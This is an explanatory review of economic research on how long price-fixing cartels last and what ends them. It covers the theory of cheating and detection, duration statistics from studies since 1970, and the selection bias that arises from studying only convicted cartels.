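# How long cartels last and what ends them: the empirical evidence

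## What a cartel is and why it might not last

A cartel is an explicit agreement among competing producers to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. The members sell less than they would in open competition, charge more, and share profits that can approach those of a monopolist. Producers of diamonds, cement, potash, sugar, vitamins and rail freight have all formed cartels, some of which fell apart within months while others lasted for decades. *What Determines Cartel Success* (2006), by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, brings together studies of these agreements to find out whether cartels can succeed, for how long, and what breaks them up.

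### Which agreements count

Rivals can also keep prices high without agreeing to. Two petrol stations on the same road may each learn that the other will match a price cut the next morning, and each may stop cutting. Economists call this tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), points out that the firms need not communicate, though the resulting prices may look much like those of an official cartel. Levenstein and Suslow leave tacit collusion out of their survey because researchers who study it mostly try to establish that it happened at all. An explicit agreement has a first meeting and usually a last one, so researchers can date it.

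They also leave out cartels run by governments, the best known of which is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. A government that limits oil output may want economic stability at home and influence abroad as well as profit, and it has means of enforcement that a private firm lacks.

Private cartels are nearly always illegal today, though the law varies with time and place. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, surveyed its members and a few other jurisdictions about what it calls "hard core cartels": agreements among competitors to set prices, rig bids, restrict output or share out markets. All 38 jurisdictions that answered treat these agreements as illegal, even without proof of harm. Twenty-two allow no exemptions. Among the rest, only Australia (163) and Japan (66) reported granting any between 2019 and 2023; the United States does not disclose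 a figure and describes its exemptions as extremely rare.

Earlier cartels often operated openly. Outside the United States, especially before the Second World War, firms signed lawful cartel contracts. They could meet freely, collect one another's sales figures and levy penalties, but no court or other outside party would enforce the contracts or make a member pay. Members of a legal cartel therefore faced much the same temptation to cheat as members of an illegal one, so it is reasonable to study the two together, as Levenstein and Suslow do. Evidence on legal cartels comes from public records, while evidence on illegal ones comes mostly from the files of courts and prosecutors.

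### Agreeing on terms, deterring cheats, keeping outsiders out

Firms that form a cartel have to agree on more than a price. They must also decide who will produce less, and each firm would prefer it to be someone else. Firms with different costs want different prices, so there may be no obvious price to settle on, and they have to bargain. The Chicago economist George Stigler pointed out in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the starting point for much later work on cartels, that buyers differ too. Large orders cost less per unit to fill than small ones, and some buyers are in more of a hurry than others, so a cartel that wants the full monopoly profit needs different prices for different classes of sale. Any lasting change in demand or costs can reopen the bargaining.

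Members must then stop one another from cheating. At the cartel's price, each extra unit sells for more than it costs to make, so any member would gain by secretly selling more at a slight discount, as long as the others kept to the agreement.

A cartel that manages both still faces competition from firms outside the agreement, which economists call the fringe. High prices encourage these firms to enter the market or expand, and they take sales from the cartel without limiting their own. Levenstein and Suslow regard entry as one of the biggest challenges cartels face and say that most theoretical models ignore it or assume it away. Theorists have focused mostly on cheating.

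### When cheating does not pay

In a simple mathematical model of the cheating problem, n firms make the same product at the same constant cost per unit. Together they can earn a monopoly profit of Π in every period, say a year, which they split equally. If any firm undercuts the agreed price, trust ends, and every firm goes back to selling at cost permanently and earns no profit.

A member that stays in earns Π/n now, Π/n next period, and so on. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ: one euro next period is worth δ euros now. For a firm that faces no risk and can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R per period, δ = 1/(1 + R), so an interest rate of 10 percent gives a discount factor of about 0.91. The value today of staying in is therefore

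Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/n × 1/(1 − δ).

A member that cheats shaves its price by a trifle, takes every customer and earns the whole of Π once. After that it earns nothing. Staying in is at least as good as cheating when

Π/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π.

Π appears on both sides and cancels, so the size of the market has no bearing on the result. What remains is 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi and colleagues work this out for two and three firms, and the same formula gives the figures for five and ten.

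| Equal firms | Each firm's share of the profit | Lowest discount factor that sustains the cartel | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 11% |

A cartel is harder to sustain with more members, because each firm gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit and can take more sales from the others by undercutting them. If every firm has a discount factor of 0.6, two firms can hold the monopoly price indefinitely, but three will end up selling at cost. Data on real cartels are needed to tell whether those with many members do break up sooner.

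The interest rates in the last column are high. A firm that can borrow at 8 percent a year is patient enough to collude even in a cartel of ten, so long as its rivals answer a price cut within the year. On this reckoning, cartels ought to be viable almost everywhere. The required discount factor rises as the assumptions move closer to real markets. If two firms compete for business only every fourth period, it goes from 0.5 to 0.84, because punishment comes late. The United States government exploited this when it bought vaccines in bulk, which made each contract more valuable and delayed the next chance to retaliate. Unequal shares also raise the requirement, since the smallest member has the most to gain from cheating and the least to lose. A firm with 10 percent of sales needs a discount factor of 0.9 even if it has only one rival. The threat of entry raises it too. If there is an even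 chance in each period that an outsider turns up and sells at cost, two incumbents need 0.67, the same as a cartel of three.

The threat must also be credible. A price war reduces the profits of the firms that punish the cheat as well as the cheat's own, and the threat of one will not deter cheating if no firm would want to carry it out.

### Stigler's case and the reply to it

The argument so far assumes that rivals see a price cut as soon as it happens, but Stigler assumed that they do not. He took it as an axiom that any agreement someone can profit from breaking must be enforced, and he thought enforcement consists mainly of detecting violations. Sellers rarely see each other's invoices, but each can check whether it is losing more customers than chance would explain. The *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), published with a reprint of his paper, compares this to a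 game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may put it down to chance, but one who loses 400 in 1,000 at the same odds will probably decide that the die is unfair and leave.

Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any single discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being discovered. With 1,000 customers, discovery is practically certain. Collusion should therefore work against small buyers but be undermined by secret discounts where buyers are few and large. For large buyers, he estimated how much business a cheating firm could win before its rivals had reason to suspect it. With ten sellers and 100 buyers, 90 percent of whom normally return to the same supplier, the firm could raise its sales by about half if each rival looked only at its own losses, but by only 29 percent if the nine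 rivals pooled their information. Where detection is slow or incomplete, he argued, a cartel must keep its price not far above the competitive level or limit itself to the sales it can monitor.

In this paper, Stigler wanted to explain why collusion works much better in some markets than in others. He warned that the literature is full of cartels wrecked by secret price-cutting partly because conspiracies that avoid it are less likely to be discovered. Many economists nonetheless concluded from the paper that cartels inevitably fail, which is a stronger claim than Stigler made.

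Game theorists answered Stigler by adding secret price cuts to the repeated game. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion*, interpreted Stigler's cartel as one that must occasionally punish its members for cheating, and argued that these punishments hold the cartel together. Ivaldi and colleagues present a simplified version in which two firms each see only their own sales, and demand vanishes altogether in some periods. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its partner has cheated. If it always assumed a slump, its partner could cheat without being punished. The firms must therefore answer every collapse in sales with a price war just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, then return to the high price. Price wars break out even though nobody cheats. If slumps occur in one period out of five, the two firms need a discount factor of at least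 0.625 to sustain collusion, compared with 0.5 without slumps. If slumps occur more than half the time, the firms cannot sustain collusion, however patient they are.

A price war can therefore mean either that a cartel has collapsed or that it is still working, and a researcher who has only the prices may not be able to tell which. On a simple reading, the incentive condition also fails to explain why cartels form and then end. Levenstein and Suslow note in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) that, read this way, it allows only markets where firms necessarily compete and markets where collusion may last forever. One explanation, which they take from the economists Harrington and Chang, is that firms start a cartel expecting the condition to hold, but after an unforeseen shock it no longer does. How often such shocks occur and how well members cope with them are empirical questions. Levenstein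 and Suslow conclude that only evidence can show whether the lure of shared profit or the temptation to cheat usually prevails.

### How economists measure survival

To study the ends of cartels, researchers use the same survival statistics that medical researchers apply to patients. Suppose 100 cartels start on the same day, and 12 percent of those still operating at the start of each year end during it. That 12 percent is the breakup rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate. Twelve cartels end in the first year, leaving 88. In the second year the rate applies to those 88, so ten or eleven more end and about 77 remain. About 53 reach their fifth anniversary, 28 their tenth and 8 their twentieth. This rate is realistic, because the 81 convicted international cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's later study lasted a combined 654 years, and so ended at a rate of roughly one for every eight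 years of collusion.

The survival curve plots the number of cartels still alive against time. If the breakup rate is constant, the curve drops steeply at first and flattens later because fewer cartels remain to break up, even though the survivors are no sturdier than before. Half the imaginary cartels break up before the end of the sixth year, but the average life is about eight years because a few last very long. If a real curve flattens faster than this, the breakup rate is falling with age, either because members learn to run the cartel better or because the fragile cartels broke up first.

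The hazard ratio measures how a particular feature changes the rate at which cartels break up. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. In this example, a ratio of 0.5 gives a rate of 6 percent, so about 73 of 100 cartels survive five years, while a ratio of 2 gives a rate of 24 percent and about 25 survive. Levenstein and Suslow's statistical model lets the underlying rate vary with a cartel's age but assumes that each feature multiplies it by the same factor at every age.

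Censoring occurs when observation stops before a cartel ends from the cause under study, so its full duration is unknown. The outbreak of the Second World War cut short many international cartels of the 1930s, and nobody can say how long they would otherwise have lasted. Similarly, when antitrust authorities raid a cartel, researchers cannot observe how long it would have lasted before a quarrel among its members ended it. Suppose 12 percent of active cartels end each year, 8 percent through quarrels and 4 percent through raids. A researcher who counts the raids as quarrels will estimate that quarrels end 12 percent of cartels a year. Dropping every raided cartel from the data also gives 12 percent, because it discards all the years in which those cartels did not quarrel.

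The solution is to count each raided cartel as at risk until the day of the raid and remove it afterwards. This gives the true rate of 8 percent a year, which implies that about 66 of the 100 cartels would have reached their fifth anniversary without raids, compared with the 53 that did. The calculation assumes that raided cartels were otherwise as likely to last as the rest. If the authorities mostly catch cartels that are already breaking up, perhaps because an unhappy member reported them, then 66 is too high.

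## How long recorded cartels lasted

Since 1970, economists have measured how long cartels lasted in about a dozen large samples. The average is usually between five and eight years, but individual cartels lasted anywhere from a few weeks to four decades. The researchers chose and dated their cases in different ways, which affects the averages.

### The samples

Three of the older studies cover international cartels, most of them lawful at the time. Paul Eckbo (1976) and James Griffin (1989) collected agreements dating back to the nineteenth century in goods such as copper, sugar and tin. Eckbo had detailed information on 23 cartels and less on another 29, and reported the two groups separately. Suslow (2005) studied 71 cartel episodes between the world wars. An episode is one continuous period of agreement, and an industry can have several.

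Two other studies cover export cartels that governments allowed. Andrew Dick (1996) followed American exporters who could legally combine under the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, and Alexis Jacquemin, Tsuruhiko Nambu and Isabelle Dewez (1981) studied Japanese ones. Other researchers studied illegal cartels. Richard Posner (1970) counted the conspiracy cases that the US Department of Justice had brought since 1890, but gave average durations only for 1950 to 1969. Joseph Gallo and colleagues (2000) covered 1955 to 1997. Levenstein and Suslow measured how long 42 international cartels prosecuted by American or European authorities in the 1990s had lasted, and later did the same for the set of 81 convicted since 1990.

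The remaining datasets are larger or more recent. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, identified 524 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found start and end dates for 490 of them. Connor (2011), in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, collected data on 645 international cartels that faced legal action anywhere in the world between 1990 and 2010. Polemis (2024), in *Are Cartels Forever?*, took 180 cartels from an OECD database of decisions by about 50 jurisdictions since 2012.

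In the table, the standard deviation measures how far individual cartels typically lie from the mean. All durations are in years.

| Study | Sample | Legal? | Mean (median) | Standard deviation; range | Under 5 years | 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo | 23 and 29 international cartels, 1819–1964 | Mostly | 3.8 and 4.6 | 2.4 and 4.7; under 1 to 18 | 60% and 57% | 12% and 18% |
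| Griffin | 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | Mostly | 7.3 | 6.3; 1 to 29 | 43% | 32% |
| Suslow, all episodes | 71 international episodes, 1920–1939 | Mostly | 8.3 | 6.2 | 40% | 37% |
| Suslow, episodes that ended before the war | 28 of the 71 | Mostly | 3.7 | 3.0; 1 to 13 | – | – |
| Posner | US prosecutions, 1950–1969 | No | 7.5 | – | – | – |
| Dick | 111 US export cartel episodes, 1918–1965 | Yes | (5.3) | – | – | – |
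| Gallo and colleagues | 688 US prosecutions, 1955–1997 | No | 5.4 | – | – | – |
| Jacquemin and colleagues | 40 Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | Yes | 10 | 1 to 19 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Levenstein and Suslow, 1990s cases | 42 international cartels | No | 5.4 | 4.7; under 1 to 20 | – | – |
| Levenstein and Suslow, later set | 81 international cartels convicted since 1990 | No | 8.1 (7) | 5.8; 1 to 29 | 30% | 23% (over 10) |
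| Levenstein and Suslow, US cases | 490 cartels prosecuted 1961–2013 | No | 6.2 (5) | 1 to 41 | – | – |
| Connor | 645 international cartels, 1990–2010 | No | 6.8 (4.8) | – | Over half | – |
| Polemis | 180 cartels, 2012–2021 | No | 6.3 (5) | 4.9; 0.1 to 28 | – | – |

Levenstein and Suslow concluded from the older averages that cartel duration has changed little over the past century. Where researchers report medians, they are lower than the means. In Connor's data the mean is 82 months and the median is 57. A single long-lived cartel can raise the mean substantially. Eckbo's averages exclude an iodine cartel that lasted 61 years, and adding it to his other 52 cartels raises their mean from 4.2 years to 5.3.

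The lowest figure in the table, Suslow's 3.7 years, is low mostly because it leaves out the cartels that were still running when the Second World War broke out. It is the mean for the 28 episodes that ended before the war. All 71 episodes, dated by the same rule, average 8.3 years, one of the highest figures in the table. In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow instead attribute the low figure to Suslow's strict dating. She counted a new cartel whenever an important member left or joined and the others rewrote the contract, so her episodes are shorter than the terms written into the contracts.

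At the other end, the Japanese export cartels averaged ten years with the active support of their government, and Levenstein and Suslow think their long lives reflect real success. Among illegal cartels, the average depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Levenstein and Suslow's two samples of international cartels from modern prosecutions averaged 5.4 and 8.1 years. Connor considers 8.1 years on the high side and calls the 81 cartels behind it a convenience sample, since Levenstein and Suslow could use only cartels with unusually full records. His own sample is much larger, but it includes cartels that the authorities had only begun to investigate. It also mixes very different groups, with cartels that fixed prices on two or more continents lasting 35 percent longer than his average and those in Eastern Europe and Asia only about half as long.

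### Two peaks and a long tail

Cartels last five or six years on average, but Levenstein and Suslow found in their survey that durations cluster in two places. Of the 42 cartels from the 1990s, many lasted only a year, and about twice as many lasted between four and six years. One of the short ones, in the pesticide aluminium phosphide, ran from January to November 1990 and collapsed after a major producer refused to go along with the higher prices. A long tail of cartels lasted more than six years, including one among makers of sorbates, a food preservative, who colluded from 1979 to 1997.

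Two of their other findings could explain this pattern. Disputes over terms tend to be most dangerous early on, and sometimes become less so as members build an organisation and learn to deal with one another. Competition from outsiders grows over time as firms respond to the high price. A new cartel would then face a high risk of breakup that falls for a few years and later rises again, producing one group of cartels that never got going and another that worked for some years before the market changed.

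The second peak, at four to six years, is much less certain than the early cluster and the long tail, which turn up repeatedly. The evidence for it comes from 42 cartels, and the second cluster spans three years while the first covers one, so each of those three years has on average about two-thirds as many endings as the first year. Levenstein and Suslow describe the durations of the 81 cartels simply as skewed, with a long tail to the right, and just under 10 percent of those cartels lasted two years or less. Among the US cases, they found that a large number of cartels lasted only a year or two. Polemis found the same in the OECD data, where the other cartels lasted up to 28 years.

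The breakup rate of the 81 cartels seems to have risen with age. If a constant 12 percent had broken up each year, about the average for this set, 47 percent would have ended within five years and 28 percent would have reached ten. In fact, only 30 percent lasted less than five years, and 23 percent lasted more than ten. These shares imply that roughly 7 percent of surviving cartels broke up each year during the first five years and nearly 20 percent a year during the next five.

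Some of that rise probably comes from how the cases were found. Levenstein and Suslow point out that a cartel that forms and folds within a few months may never attract the authorities' attention, so a sample of convicted cartels will lack many early failures. Prosecutors also stepped up their work on international cartels in the mid-1990s, when many of these cartels were already several years old. The low rate in the early years is therefore weak evidence that cartels rarely end soon after they form.

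### Why case studies give a longer average

Historians and economists have also studied single industries in depth. Levenstein and Suslow selected 19 of these industries, covering 50 cartel episodes, for the quality of the research. The episodes lasted 14 years on average, well above almost every duration in the table, with a standard deviation of 19.6 years. But the median was six years, about the same as in the large samples.

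A handful of very long cartels account for the gap. The diamond cartel led by De Beers lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown, and then another twenty. Three shipping cartels averaged 51 years each. The South African cement cartel lasted 40 years, as did one of two American parcel delivery cartels. Swedish brewers had one cartel that lasted 50 years and another that lasted eight. These five industries contain ten of the episodes but about 430 of the roughly 700 years of collusion in the set. The other forty episodes average a little under seven years.

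Levenstein and Suslow suspect that such long-lived cartels turn up so often in case studies because scholars tend to pick industries with either a long history of cartels or an interesting history of forming and breaking them. Researchers also need records, which survive and become public for many different reasons. Selection can also favour short-lived cartels. The Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railroads that set freight rates in the 1880s, is the case modern economists have studied most, and it is the least stable in the set, with three episodes averaging less than two years. Prosecutors and historians choose their cases differently, so the 14-year figure cannot be used to check the averages from prosecuted cartels. The medians are a better guide to how long an ordinary cartel lasted.

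### When a cartel begins and ends

Each duration in the table depends on a start date and an end date, and for most modern international cartels both were negotiated. Nearly all of the accused firms plead guilty instead of going to trial. According to Levenstein and Suslow, the government settles the "cartel period" in private so that it can set fines and possibly prison terms, then announces the dates in a press release.

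The graphite electrode cartel shows how far official dates can differ. Graphite electrodes are large carbon columns used to melt scrap metal in electric steel furnaces. The US Department of Justice dated the cartel from July 1992 to June 1997. The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, dated its start to May 1992 and its end to either 1996 or 1998, depending on the company. A researcher therefore has to choose between durations of about four, five and six years for the same cartel. Polemis also warns that some firms and authorities may negotiate the official duration, which would add an unknown amount of error to the data.

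Recorded durations can understate how long cartels lasted, because the start date is usually less certain than the end date. Levenstein and Suslow begin each of the 81 cartels with the first known agreement between any two members, but say that in many cases the authorities or customers suspected an earlier start and could not prove it. In Eastern Europe and Asia, where some antitrust laws are recent, Connor notes that the official start of some cartels is the day the law took effect, even if the firms had been colluding for years. This may account for part of the short average he found there.

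Members may disagree about whether their cartel has ended. The producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics, began colluding in 1971, the earliest start among the 81 cartels. Around 1992 relations between them became tense. Two of the firms, Akzo and Peroxid Chemie, later told the European Commission that one cartel had ended then and another had begun. A third, Atochem, said that the same agreement had continued but had not worked well for a time. The original cartel lasted about 21 years by the first account and longer by the second. Levenstein and Suslow date the end of a cartel to when its members give up trying to collude, because that is generally what an outsider can observe. Under this rule a cartel continues as long as its members are still negotiating, whatever has happened to its prices.

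Many industries have formed one cartel after another, which raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Griffin counted seven episodes in sugar between 1926 and about 1981, lasting 2, 4, 2, 2, 5, 3 and 3 years. The last three began in 1968, 1974 and 1978, with gaps of about a year between them. Counted separately, the seven cartels lasted three years on average. If the last three are treated as one cartel with two interruptions, it lasted about 13 years. Eckbo's steel data are even more broken up, with a four-year cartel from 1926, a second of six months, a third of about two months in 1931, and a fourth of six years from 1933.

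Copper producers formed cartels in 1888, 1918, 1926, 1935 and 1968, which lasted 2, 4, 6, 4 and 19 years. Levenstein and Suslow see a pattern in which each cartel outlasted the one before, which suggests that members learned from experience. But the 1935 cartel was shorter-lived than the 1926 one, and the case for learning depends heavily on the 1968 cartel, which the economist Jaime Marquez left out when he reused Griffin's data in 1994. The sugar cartels show no clear trend.

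A cartel with gaps between episodes should be counted as one long cartel if the gaps were price wars of the kind Green and Porter describe, and as several short ones if the agreement collapsed each time. Large samples seldom contain enough detail to tell, but historians with access to the firms' papers can do better. In her study of bromine producers, Levenstein found price wars that began with quarrels over the terms of the agreement, and she treated these as endings. This gives shorter durations than assuming that a cartel survives its price wars.

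Dates fixed in a plea bargain also weaken the comparison between old and new cartels, because they always form one unbroken run of years and so omit any pause in the collusion. Connor observes that nearly all the modern cartels in his data have a single episode, whereas the older studies measured industries that collude on and off. If prosecutors had dated the sugar cartels of 1968 to 1981, they might well have recorded a single conspiracy. Modern averages of six to eight years may therefore include some idle time that the older averages leave out. Cartel durations appear stable over a century, but they could have risen or fallen.

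### Duration and the effect on price

Economists measure how long cartels last mainly because it is easier than measuring how much they raise prices. To measure the price effect, a researcher must estimate what buyers would have paid without the cartel, and Levenstein and Suslow report that few have tried to do so rigorously. The estimate is harder if firms tend to form cartels when prices are already falling. A cartel that stops the fall may then have a large effect even though prices look the same before and after.

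A cartel can last for years without achieving much. A British government survey of agreements from before the Second World War found that members in some industries had carried them out only in part or not at all. Firms can sign a contract and attend meetings while selling as before, and members who expect conditions to improve have a reason to keep the organisation alive. Sometimes a producer outside the cartel makes it ineffective. The makers of methionine, an animal feed additive, kept their agreement going although Monsanto, a large and growing producer, refused to join. According to Levenstein and Suslow, the cartel no longer had much effect on price by the time one of its members confessed. They say they cannot separate the cartels in their set of 81 that worked from those that merely kept meeting.

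Many of the American export cartels may be of the second kind. Dick found that those with a joint sales agency, which sold the members' goods for them, had a median life of about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 years for those whose members shipped separately. This is surprising, because a joint agency should make cheating harder. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many associations without an agency were not really fixing prices, so their members had no high price to undercut and nothing to quarrel over. If they are right, some of the longest-lasting cartels in the data did little to raise prices.

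In Eckbo's data, by contrast, the cartels that were better at raising prices lasted longer. He called a cartel "efficient" if it could raise its price to 200 percent above the cost of producing and distributing the good. In his first sample the efficient cartels lasted an average of 5 years and the others 3.1, and in his second the averages were 8 and 2.7. This may be because members with large profits have more to lose by breaking up, or because the same market conditions favour both high prices and long life. However, his threshold is very high, and the 52 cartels are too few to settle the matter.

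A short-lived cartel can still do substantial harm. The two tea cartels lasted only three and a half years on average, but prices rose by 80 percent in 1933 after the producers re-established their agreement. Some of that rise may have had other causes, since the worst of the Depression was passing. The graphite electrode cartel lasted five years, which is about average, and American and European authorities fined it more than 600 million dollars. Levenstein and Suslow take these fines as a rough sign of how much the cartel overcharged its customers.

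### Cartels compared with new firms

To judge whether five to eight years is a long time, Levenstein and Suslow compare cartels with new firms. They cite Paul Geroski's 1995 survey of research on market entry, which reports that 61.5 percent of new American firms between 1963 and 1982 left within five years and 79.6 percent within ten. Fewer cartels ended in their first five years. In the samples with figures for both five and ten years, between 12.5 and 60 percent ended in under five years, with 30 percent for the 81 convicted cartels. Within ten years, about 77 percent of the 81 had ended, close to the share of new firms that had left. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cartels are perhaps not dramatically different from other economic organisations.

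The comparison helps counter the belief that cartels inevitably collapse at once, but it makes them look more durable than they are. Geroski's figures include firms that failed within months, while the records of prosecuted cartels miss many agreements that ended as quickly. New firms are also a weak standard because they are often small and untested, whereas the modern international cartels consist mostly of a few very large multinationals that had competed with one another in several markets before they agreed to stop.

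## Whether convicted cartels are typical of all cartels

Almost everything economists know about illegal cartels comes from the ones that authorities caught. *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil* (Burnier da Silveira, 2025) covers all 120 cartels that the Brazilian competition authority had punished by the end of 2022, but it leaves out the ones the authority missed. Nobody knows how many cartels go undetected. Most of the published opinions that Connor gathered in an article for Competition Policy International put the share of cartels that authorities have uncovered since the Second World War at between 10 and 33 percent. If these opinions are right, at least two-thirds of illegal cartels are missing from the samples economists study.

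Cartels that were never convicted probably include more early failures than the convicted ones, and perhaps more well-run cartels that left little evidence. Levenstein and Suslow (2004), in *International Cartels Then and Now*, refer to an "idiot test" in their selection because they were collecting firms that got caught, while firms with "keener leadership" in an industry with few producers might avoid competition without an explicit agreement. Convicted cartels may also be untypical in whom they sell to. The 52 international cartels in that study sold almost nothing directly to consumers. Perhaps cartels seldom form in retail trade, which usually has many sellers, or perhaps shoppers are less likely than industrial buyers to notice that a price is fixed.

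Economists have disagreed about whether the average duration of five to eight years is too low or too high for cartels as a whole. Bryant and Eckard, who estimated in 1991 how likely American cartels were to get caught, suggested that caught cartels typically last no longer than uncaught ones, which can carry on. Connor and Lande took a similar view in 2012. Levenstein and Suslow expected the average to be too high, because cartels that failed early are missing from the data.

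### Fragile and sturdy cartels

A made-up example shows that each side has identified a real effect. Suppose 600 cartels form. Half are fragile and collapse at a rate of 0.5 a year, and half are sturdy and collapse at a rate of 0.05. The authorities detect every active cartel at the same rate, 0.1 a year, and never learn of one that has already collapsed. With constant rates, a cartel's average life is one divided by the sum of its collapse and detection rates.

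A fragile cartel ends undetected at a rate of 0.5 a year and is detected at a rate of 0.1. Its total rate of ending is 0.6 a year, so it lasts 1.7 years on average, and one ending in six is a detection. A sturdy cartel ends undetected at a rate of only 0.05 a year and is detected at the same rate of 0.1. Its total rate is 0.15, so it lasts 6.7 years on average, and two endings in three are detections.

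| | Fragile | Sturdy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels formed | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Average duration (years) | 1.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Cartels convicted | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Average duration of convicted cartels (years) | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Average duration if nobody detected cartels (years) | 2 | 20 | 11 |

The 250 convicted cartels lasted 5.7 years on average, about a third longer than the 4.2-year average for all the cartels that formed. Half of all the cartels were fragile, but only a fifth of the convicted ones were, because most fragile cartels collapsed before anyone found them. A researcher who has only the convicted cartels will therefore overestimate how long cartels last under enforcement, which is the error Levenstein and Suslow had in mind. But the same cartels would have lasted 11 years, about twice as long, if no authority had been looking for them, so the convicted average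 underestimates how long cartels would last without enforcement.

The average can also be too low if some cartels are easier to catch than others. Suppose that all cartels collapse at a rate of 0.1 a year, but authorities detect half of them at a rate of 0.05 a year and the other half, perhaps those with more talkative members, at a rate of 0.3. The easily detected cartels end sooner and are more likely to end up in court, so convicted cartels last 3.8 years on average, compared with 4.6 years for all cartels.

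### Harrington and Wei's model

If all cartels have the same constant rates of collapse and detection, convicted cartels last as long on average as the others. Suppose that cartels collapse at a rate of 0.1 a year and authorities detect them at a rate of 0.05. A third of endings are then detections, whatever the cartel's age, so the convicted cartels are a random third of the population, and both groups last 6.7 years on average. The averages are equal because detection shortens the lives of convicted cartels, while the others escape conviction only by collapsing first, which also tends to happen early.

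Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (2017) uses a general model to study how convicted cartels differ from the rest. The same number of new cartels forms in every period. In each period, a cartel collapses with probability λ. If it collapses, authorities discover it with probability β. If it does not, they discover and end it with probability ρ. The model leaves out dating errors and assumes an unlimited number of cartels, so any difference between convicted cartels and the rest comes from selection alone.

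A cartel survives a period with probability s = (1 − λ)(1 − ρ). The number of cartels that end after exactly t periods is proportional to sᵗ⁻¹, and so is the number that authorities discover after exactly t periods. Since the two sets of durations have the same shape, they have the same average:

1/(1 − s) = 1/(λ + ρ − λρ).

Harrington and Wei then let the three probabilities vary from one cartel to another. Each type's share of convicted cartels now depends on how many of that type form, how likely authorities are to discover one in a given period, and how long it lasts. Variation in the chance of collapse makes the average life of convicted cartels longer than that of all cartels, as in the example of fragile and sturdy cartels, while variation in the chance of discovery makes it shorter. The bias disappears if authorities discover every cartel that collapses, because the convicted cartels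 are then the whole population. Leniency programmes, which let a member escape punishment by confessing, could make this happen, since members of a collapsed cartel no longer lose any profit by reporting it. A new programme can also distort the record for a time, because, as Zhou (2011) argues in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, the average life of discovered cartels first rises and only later falls when detection improves.

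Harrington and Wei calculated how large the bias would be under 81 combinations of assumptions, with average yearly chances of collapse and discovery between 5 and 15 percent. It was below 20 percent in most of them. The largest bias, about 34 percent, arose when the chance of collapse was high on average and varied greatly between cartels, while discovery was rare and about equally likely for all. The results were similar when they assumed that fragile cartels were also easier to discover.

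### How large the bias is in American data

Harrington and Wei then fitted the model to 224 price-fixing cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and were later successfully prosecuted by the US Department of Justice. The cartels lasted 5.8 years on average. The researchers left out later cartels because the department overhauled its leniency programme in 1993, which may have changed the chances of collapse and discovery.

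Durations alone cannot determine how much cartels differ from one another, so they used a Bayesian method. They began with a wide range of possible populations of cartels, treated all as equally plausible, and then gave more weight to those most likely to produce the 224 observed durations. They concluded that the average duration of all cartels might be up to 15 percent longer or up to 10 percent shorter than that of convicted cartels, which puts it between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. They estimated that a cartel has a 17 percent chance of ending in any given year, through collapse or discovery, with a likely range of 14 to 20 percent.

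These errors are fairly small, but the method could not have detected some of the larger ones. Harrington and Wei capped the average chance of collapse at 20 percent a year and assumed that the chances cluster around a single value, which rules out a population that is half fragile and half sturdy. They also rounded durations up to whole years, so a cartel that lasted three weeks counts the same as one that lasted eleven months. They considered two ways to date the cartels and rejected the one that made the most common duration well over a year, partly because it fitted their model less well. If each cartel's chance of ending never changes, the breakup rate of a mixed group can only fall with age, because the fragile cartels drop out. But among Levenstein and Suslow's 81 convicted cartels, the rate seems to have risen with age.

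The data did not settle whether convicted cartels last longer or shorter than cartels in general. Harrington and Wei's starting assumptions put the average bias at almost exactly zero, and the data on 224 cartels narrowed the range around zero without moving its centre. They present their figures as better than earlier estimates but not definitive. The estimates give some reason to trust the average duration for cartels that survived long enough to be worth prosecuting, but little information about how many attempts failed within weeks.

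### Estimates of the chance of getting caught

Bryant and Eckard used the durations of 184 cartels that American authorities convicted between 1961 and 1988 to estimate that the yearly chance of discovery and conviction was between 13 and 17 percent. Their estimate became a standard figure in debates about cartel fines. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008) used the same method on 86 European Commission convictions between 1969 and 2007 and estimated about 13 percent. Ivaldi, Jenny and Khimich (2015) obtained 24 percent for more than 200 cartels in over 20 developing countries. Harrington and Wei, who report all three estimates, show that they measure something other than the chance of discovery and conviction.

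Researchers can estimate from durations alone how fast cartels end, but not how much of that is due to the authorities. If the yearly chance of ending is 15 percent, discovery could account for nearly all of it or hardly any. The published figures are therefore upper limits on the chance of getting caught. Many researchers have used them as estimates of that chance, including Harrington in earlier work, as he and Wei acknowledge.

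The table applies their formulas to cartels that all have a 17 percent chance of ending each year, on the assumption that authorities are as likely to discover a cartel that has just collapsed as one that is still active. The convicted cartels have exactly the same durations in all four rows.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share of cartels never caught | Average duration without authorities |
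|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.3% | 88% | 6.5 years |
| 5% | 12.6% | 71% | 7.9 years |
| 10% | 7.8% | 41% | 13 years |
| 15% | 2.4% | 12% | 43 years |

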